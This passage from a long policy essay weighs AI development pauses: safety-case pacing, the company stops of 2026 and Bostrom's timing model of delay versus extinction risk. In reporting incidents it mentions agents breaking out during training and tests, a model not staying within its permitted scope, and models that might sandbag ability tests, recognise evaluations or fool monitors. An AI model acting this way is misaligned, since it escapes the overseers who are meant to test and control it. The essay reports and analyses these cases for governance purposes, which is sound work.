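A company that promised to stop whenever the risk exceeded 1% could continue only in the first row. The number of tests matters much less than the share of breakdowns that none of them can reveal, and nobody knows that share. Someone like Soares would put it close to 100%, while Leike's optimism about measured misbehaviour makes most sense if it is small.

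Developers can learn something about how much misalignment goes undetected by deliberately training a model with a hidden flaw and asking a separate team to find it. If the team found nine out of ten such flaws, developers could reasonably estimate that no more than about a tenth are undetectable. But people can plant only the kinds of misalignment they have thought of, and a breakdown caused by growing capabilities may be a different kind.

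It is also optimistic to assume the tests are independent. If all five rely on the model's written reasoning, a model that leaves out the incriminating part passes them all. Adding tests that use other kinds of evidence, such as the model's internal activity, would reduce the share that goes undetected more than repeating the same tests.

### The stops of 2026

Companies stopped or delayed work at least seven times in the second half of 2026, so it is possible to check whether thresholds or incidents prompted each decision.

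OpenAI accounted for four of these. In early August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it stopped internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Later that month it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links this pause to a series of security incidents, in one of which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay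 within its permitted scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed its next large training run, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

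| Stop | What came before it | Did it follow a rule set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal work on Astra (August) | Doubt about the Critical hacking level | Largely: the level already existed |
| OpenAI, some reinforcement learning (August) | The break-in at Hugging Face | No, an incident |
| Anthropic, hacking evaluations and some training (August) | Break-ins by its own models during tests | No, an incident |
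| OpenAI, training and evaluation (September) | Security incidents, including the agent that reached a chatbot | No, an incident |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal tests | No published threshold, but a test did prompt it |
| Anthropic, next training run (November) | A new, higher security standard | No, the company raised the standard at the time |
| Anthropic, general releases (November) | Worry that safeguards were falling behind | No published threshold |

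Only the first stop clearly resulted from a published threshold, and it was brief. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with the full hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A supporter of conditional commitments could fairly call this a success, since the company recognised a dangerous ability and restricted it. But the danger was misuse, which limiting access can reduce, and limiting access would do little about a model that misbehaved inside the company.

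OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging for anyone worried about alignment, because it followed a test that revealed a fault in the model's behavior, not only in its capabilities. However, this was the kind of fault that a test can reveal, and by December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The companies could have decided not to make these stops. OpenAI cites the September pause as an example of "consequential safety decisions" that it makes without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Anthropic's founders told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. No public rule determines when they will slow it.

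### Pacing by safety case

Amodei and OpenAI now support pacing by safety case, in which a company stops at a threshold unless it can show, with evidence, that going further is acceptable. This is a stronger conditional promise than a test-based policy, under which a company continues unless it finds a danger.

Amodei suggested something like this in September. According to NDTV Profit, once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. He considered limits on compute easier to evade than assessments of behaviour. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his November proposals for a law include such thresholds. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence follow the same principle, though the company accepts that applying them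 would take some judgement.

Promising to stop at a threshold is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In theory, it also slows development by the right amount, because companies can write good safety cases quickly if alignment is easy and have to wait if it is hard.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned. Monitoring can greatly reduce the risk. If there were an 11% chance that tests had missed severe misalignment, and monitoring stopped nine out of ten misaligned models, the chance of disaster would be about 1%.

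The report also lists ways its argument could be wrong. A model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as developers scale it up, which is close to what Soares predicts, or models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Either would weaken several of the claims at once. Monitoring might also fail at the same time as the tests, since a model able to fool one is more likely to fool the other.

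#### The case against it

Westover's first main objection is that safety cases would stop development too late. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He argues that even a perfect test for dangerous releases would not be enough, because a spy could steal the methods behind a model the company had rightly held back. His second objection is that other companies and countries would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice and leaves more time to negotiate.

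His argument about theft is strongest against rules that cover only public releases. Amodei would also require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, so a regulator could act before there was anything dangerous to steal. The point about credibility is harder to answer, since Anthropic promised to pause and withdrew that promise less than three years later.

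Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement in confusing cases, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. He expects auditors to end up approving dangerous development. They might also favour some companies over others.

This objection follows almost directly from the hard-alignment hypothesis. If no current agenda addresses the problem, an honest auditor would reject every safety case above some level of capability, so pacing development by safety case would become a halt. The rule would change nothing if the auditor were lenient and approved the cases. Amodei opposes a halt and expects companies to be able to write convincing cases, so his support for the rule depends on an optimism about alignment that MIRI disputes.

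Westover accepts that a company may sometimes wait too long under such a rule, and that a hostile country could then overtake it. He also wants a proper science of risk assessment. But he would start slowing development immediately, because he thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and the companies' security failures already show that going at full speed is unsafe.

### Repairs

#### Early thresholds based on ability alone

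A company could promise to stop at a stated level of ability no matter how well the model behaves, so a misaligned model could not lift the restriction by passing alignment tests. The model might still deliberately underperform on ability tests, but if the threshold is low enough, it should not yet be able to deceive its testers consistently.

The threshold would need a margin for growth between tests. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, that margin lasts almost ten months. At the doubled pace that Anthropic now expects, it lasts less than five, which may be too short to design and run a careful trial. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size, though such uncertainty is normally a reason for a larger margin.

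In its current policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. A threshold that led to a real stop would work much like a ceiling, and someone would still have to decide what evidence would justify lifting it. Tests that found no problems would not be enough if many failures didn't show up in testing.

#### Outside auditors

METR's review shows how much an outsider can add. It found that the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration, which other outsiders could not have known. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. METR also described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by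 arguing that the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. But the chief executive and another Anthropic official decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, so a reviewer can embarrass the company but cannot stop it. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

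An audit would have more force if the company agreed that a credible outside finding that it had plausibly crossed a threshold would count as a crossing. Under such a rule, METR's doubts about the July models would have counted as a crossing, and Anthropic would not have been the only judge of whether it had reached its own threshold.

#### Legal force

A law could prevent a company from rewriting its promise when a rival pulls ahead. It would also remove much of the reason to do so, at least among American companies, because they would all face the same rule. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises a law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The law would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report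 at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and submit to outside testing. A government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. In November Amodei said regulators should also be able to block internal training and use.

Critics doubt that the companies would accept a law with real force. Mowshowitz strongly supports independently audited risk reports but does not see how to write rules for them that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic has already written a document separate from its own policy to comply with California's law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's articles, includes criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who calls this document weaker and says it has no binding provisions on internal use. Calvin also objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress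 seems to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.

The standard of proof matters especially for an alignment breakdown, because an agency that had to prove danger would have no evidence if no test could reveal the breakdown. The law would have to let the agency refuse permission simply because nobody yet knows how to show that a system is safe.

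## The cost of acting if alignment turns out to be easier

An agency that approves only systems proven safe will sometimes refuse a safe one. A halt or a long slowdown can also turn out to be unnecessary. If alignment would have held as capabilities grew, or if an existing method would have fixed it in time, the delay prevented no alignment failure, and people went without any benefits better AI would have brought.

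That loss might include a great many lives. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for advocating measures against human extinction, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die without much better medicine.

### Bostrom's model

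In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now. He said in reply to comments on the paper that he would not defend this as the correct stance, but that it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth studying separately.

#### Now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it.

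1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left.
2. A successful superintelligence would develop medicine that reverses ageing. Everyone's risk of death would fall to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).
3. The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, so life expectancy after it is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.

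Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

On this measure, building superintelligence with a 90% chance of extinction is better than never building it. The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67%.

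The break-even risk also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, then under Bostrom's assumptions 40 years count as about 18 and 1,400 years as about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

#### Waiting for safer AI

In a second version, safety researchers reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and people choose when to launch. Another year of waiting raises life expectancy as long as

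*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Here *p* is the current risk of catastrophe, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. *m*₀ is today's annual death rate (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*₁ is the annual death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The left side is the risk that another year of work removes, and the right side is roughly the extra chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

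If safety work cuts the extinction risk *p* by 10% a year, the benefit of waiting longer equals the cost when *p* is about 19%. People who start with a 50% risk should therefore wait 9.4 years and then accept the remaining 19% risk.

The table shows the best delay without discounting, followed in brackets by the best delay at a 3% discount rate.

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
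|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now (launch now) | Launch now (never) | Launch now (never) |
| 1% | Launch now (launch now) | Launch now (29 years) | 31 years (93 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 15.5 years (17.4 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.8 years (4.9 years) |

The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31, an error that a reader found by rerunning the formula.

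Waits are short when safety work is fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The top row is closest to the hard-alignment hypothesis, under which no current research reduces the risk. In that row, at a 95% risk, the discount rate alone determines whether the best choice is to launch now or never. The model is therefore a poor guide for anyone who accepts the hypothesis, and more useful to people who expect steady progress.

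Even for them, it overstates how many people die during a wait. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion, more than three times the real number. The rate is too high because Bostrom averages over the rest of people's lives, and most people alive today are young. With the real rate of about 0.76%, the best wait for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to about 11 years. Allowing for the ageing of today's population would shorten that wait a little. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest therefore depends heavily on this simplification.

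#### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, researchers cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. An initial risk of 50% would fall to about 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The best choice in this scenario is to launch after 1.3 years, when the rate of risk reduction drops to 5% a year.

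In Bostrom's analysis, it is often best to shorten the time before the system exists, if people can also do that. If superintelligence would otherwise be five years away and the initial risk is 50%, they should skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

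Bostrom's strategy assumes that developers can hold a finished system and study it safely. In a sharp left turn, that system may already be deceiving them, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. The strategy also requires a developer to be far enough ahead of competitors to take time for this study, and Bostrom estimates current leads at a few months. His strategy is much more attractive if alignment fails gradually and visibly than if it fails all at once.

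### Deaths per year of delay

A simpler sum avoids the question of when to launch. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year of delay then costs 62 million lives, and it breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 18% should want the delay. Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.76% should not, even if the year would remove all of it. (This slightly overstates the cost of delay, because a launch that fails saves nobody. With a 20% chance of failure, the expected cost is 50 million lives.)

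| What counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Lives, if superintelligence prevents every death | 0.76 points |
| Lives, if it prevents half | 0.38 points |
| Lives, if it prevents a tenth | 0.08 points |
| Life-years, with ordinary lifespans | 0.19 points |
| Life-years, if everyone could live another 1,400 years | 0.76 points |
| Lives, including 100 billion future people | 0.06 points |
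| Lives, including a trillion future people | 0.006 points |

The fourth row assumes that a person who dies this year would otherwise have lived another 10 years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Most people who die in a given year are old, so counting life-years makes delay look less harmful. That advantage disappears if superintelligence can make old people young again, because an 80-year-old who dies would then lose as many years as a child.

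Whether a delay is justified depends most on how much weight future generations get. A year's delay would at worst postpone their lives, while extinction would prevent them. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, an even smaller cut would justify a year's delay.

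The threshold stays slightly above zero because a delay also prolongs dangers that superintelligence might remove. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together had a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people there might be. The last two rows leave this out.

Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. A reader of Bostrom's paper reran its model for someone willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the person's remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008.

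### Objections to the gamble

#### The medical gains

Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But he assumes the death rate falls at once when superintelligence arrives. Slow trials would not much reduce the harm of a delay, since a year's delay would still postpone the treatments by a year. It matters more how many deaths the treatments would eventually prevent, and whose. One of his readers asked why everyone would get them, when rich people or powerful countries might keep them for themselves.

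Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would change his answer considerably. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, with fewer deaths over that time than in ten years at today's rates. In one scenario with an initial risk of 95%, the best pause grows from about 6 years to about 25 if ordinary death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 first.

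Another reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though his result depends on it. The objection is fair, and it affects which response is best. A ceiling that permits specialised medical AI, as Aguirre's does, would probably lead to fewer deaths from delayed cures than a treaty that stops nearly all progress. How many fewer depends on whether curing ageing takes a general system or only very good tools.

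#### Who may impose it

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population, but he doubts that a majority would agree. He imagines asking people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and expects most to reject the question rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%.

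Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can always reply that he only worked out what one ethical view implies, but readers will remember the surgery analogy. Bostrom gave roughly that reply to another critic, and conceded that people might quote the paper as if it made the bolder claim. He also said that a patient may want an analysis of the options before deciding. That is a good defence of doing the analysis, but it leaves open who the patient is when one company's decision affects everyone.

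Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also mean the expected share of people who die. One reader applied this to the 97% figure and pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would also break even, which most people would call monstrous. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only when life expectancy rises and does not make the risk acceptable. He added that many people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

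Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports polls showing wide support for safety rules. This suggests that few Americans would accept odds like Bostrom's, but the pollsters did not ask about a cure for ageing.

A pause also raises a problem of consent, because people who are dying did not agree to wait. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would further shorten the delays he arrives at. A vote could at least decide the matter openly, though children and future generations would have no say.

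Bostrom's analysis also omits outcomes worse than death. Some of his readers fear, for example, that a few powerful people could use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. This possibility weighs against an early launch even if alignment is easy.

### Other costs of a mistaken pause

#### A lead for authoritarian states

The harm from letting China overtake the United States during a pause is greatest if alignment turns out to be easy, because the Chinese government would then get a system that obeyed it rather than one it could not control. Amodei's optimism about alignment and his worry about authoritarian states therefore support each other.

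A treaty that binds both the United States and China would mostly remove this cost, which is why *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on the AI Futures Project's scenario, calls a joint regime with China the scenario's linchpin. If China secretly broke the treaty, the United States would be worse off than with no treaty.

#### Power for whoever enforces the pause

Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. He also warns that governments might exempt national security, which would move AI work from companies to the military. There it would have less democratic oversight and focus more on destructive uses, and a small group could more easily use it to seize power. An international ban without exemptions would avoid some of these dangers, but would be harder to leave if it proved unnecessary.

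Doing nothing also concentrates power. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, note that companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay will mean a much larger gap between a company's models and those available to everyone else.

#### Lost growth

Better AI could make people richer as well as healthier. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee, warns that alarm about recursive self-improvement could lead to bans on AI progress in fields such as biomedicine. He compares this to the climate movement, which in his view drifted from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth and energy use in general. But he says humans must keep practical control over AI development and supports laws to ensure it, so he objects mainly to broad restrictions.

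Existing models would stay available, though, and Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people have barely begun to use them. If so, a pause would do little harm to growth in its first years and more later, as companies ran out of new uses for the models. A badly designed pause could also lead to a long slump.

#### Lost credibility

If governments pause AI development and nothing bad happens, voters may conclude that the warnings were wrong. Bostrom worries that people would then refuse a later pause that they needed. Something similar could happen without a pause, if researchers called loudly for one, nobody listened and no catastrophe followed. He also thinks a campaign for a pause could provoke AI companies and their supporters to join in playing down the risks, leaving safety researchers with less money and influence.

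A successful pause could have the same effect. If researchers used it to fix alignment, the public would see years of restrictions and no disaster, just as it would if the danger had never existed. Advocates could reduce this problem by saying beforehand what they expect to find and what evidence would make them end the pause early. MIRI would find that difficult, since Soares expects little evidence in advance.

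### Comparing the two errors

If the hard-alignment hypothesis is true, continuing AI development would lead to human extinction, which would kill as many people as about 132 years of deaths at the present rate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, considers several futures and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all except the one where governments build an off switch they can use to halt development.

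| | Alignment is easier | The hard-alignment hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments pause** | Up to 62 million deaths for each year of delay, slower growth, possible abuse of power | Time to find a solution, which may not come |
| **Governments do not pause** | Early benefits, though misuse and concentrated power remain dangers | Probable extinction |

How likely the hypothesis must be for a pause to make sense depends on how much the pause would help. Let *q* be the chance that the hypothesis is true, *k* the chance that a pause would turn the catastrophe into a success, *s* the share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent, and *D* the length of the pause in years. Counting only people alive now, and assuming that a breakdown kills everyone, the pause is worthwhile if

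*q* × *k* × 8.2 billion > (1 − *q*) × *s* × 62 million × *D*

For a ten-year pause, the lowest value of *q* that justifies it is as follows.

| Chance that the pause prevents the catastrophe | If superintelligence prevents all deaths | If it prevents a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 4% |
| 25% | 23% | 7% |
| 10% | 43% | 16% |

These figures leave out births and deaths during the pause, future generations, and the political costs, which nobody can confidently express in lives. They also leave out any benefit of a mistaken pause, although the extra time would help people prepare for misuse, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or securing laboratories against AI-designed viruses.

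Someone who gives the hypothesis a 25% probability should support a ten-year pause if they think it has an even chance of working, but oppose it if they think the chance is only one in ten. This holds even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would abolish death. The hypothesis tends to lower the pause's chance of working, because it implies that no existing research is close to a solution. A convinced pessimist therefore has to argue for a halt that lasts until someone finds a new approach. This calculation does not work for a halt that long, because most people alive today might die of ordinary causes before it ended.

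### Reversibility and low-regret preparation

The simplest argument for erring on the side of caution is that governments can end an unnecessary pause, but nobody can undo extinction. People can act on this argument before they know which error they are making.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because some effects of a pause are permanent. Deaths during the pause cannot be reversed, and a rival may keep the lead it gained. Bostrom also describes how a temporary pause could continue by default. If the decision-makers are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades is always in their interest, and by then a new group with the same interest has replaced them.

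Some pauses are easier to reverse than others. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A ban by one government could last longer than it should, and an enforced global ban could last indefinitely because no country would be left to break it. But the most easily reversed pause also protects least if alignment is hard, since researchers are unlikely to develop a new theory of alignment in a few months.

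People can decide when to launch as evidence comes in, rather than fixing a date in advance. Bostrom models this with safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its true risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause by about two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, but the improvement depends on risky systems failing the tests. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, good results would lead people to launch too soon.

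In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), the Institute for Progress favours preparing for a slowdown without yet committing to one. It gives two reasons to act despite the uncertainty. The first is that automated AI research might be very dangerous. The second, which holds even if alignment is easy, is that if the government does nothing, a public backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

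Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They therefore accept only measures that meet five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
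- They do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

These rules address most of the costs of a mistaken pause. The recommendations cover seven areas, including better information for the government, technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, and defences against AI-driven disruption. The group also proposes extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks. That measure is less clearly low-regret, since it could lead China to race harder and make an agreement less likely.

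MIRI and the Institute for Progress disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both want the US government to prepare for international agreements. Governments that developed verification technology now would lose little if alignment proved easy. If it proved hard, they could start a pause sooner, perhaps by years, because they would already know how to check each other's chips.

Preparation alone does not slow AI, so it protects people only if governments later decide to use it and still have time. Governments would also need better information than they have now. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, finds that no company systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how much AI-generated ideas improve its models. Requiring companies to report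 these figures would cost far less than even a short pause.
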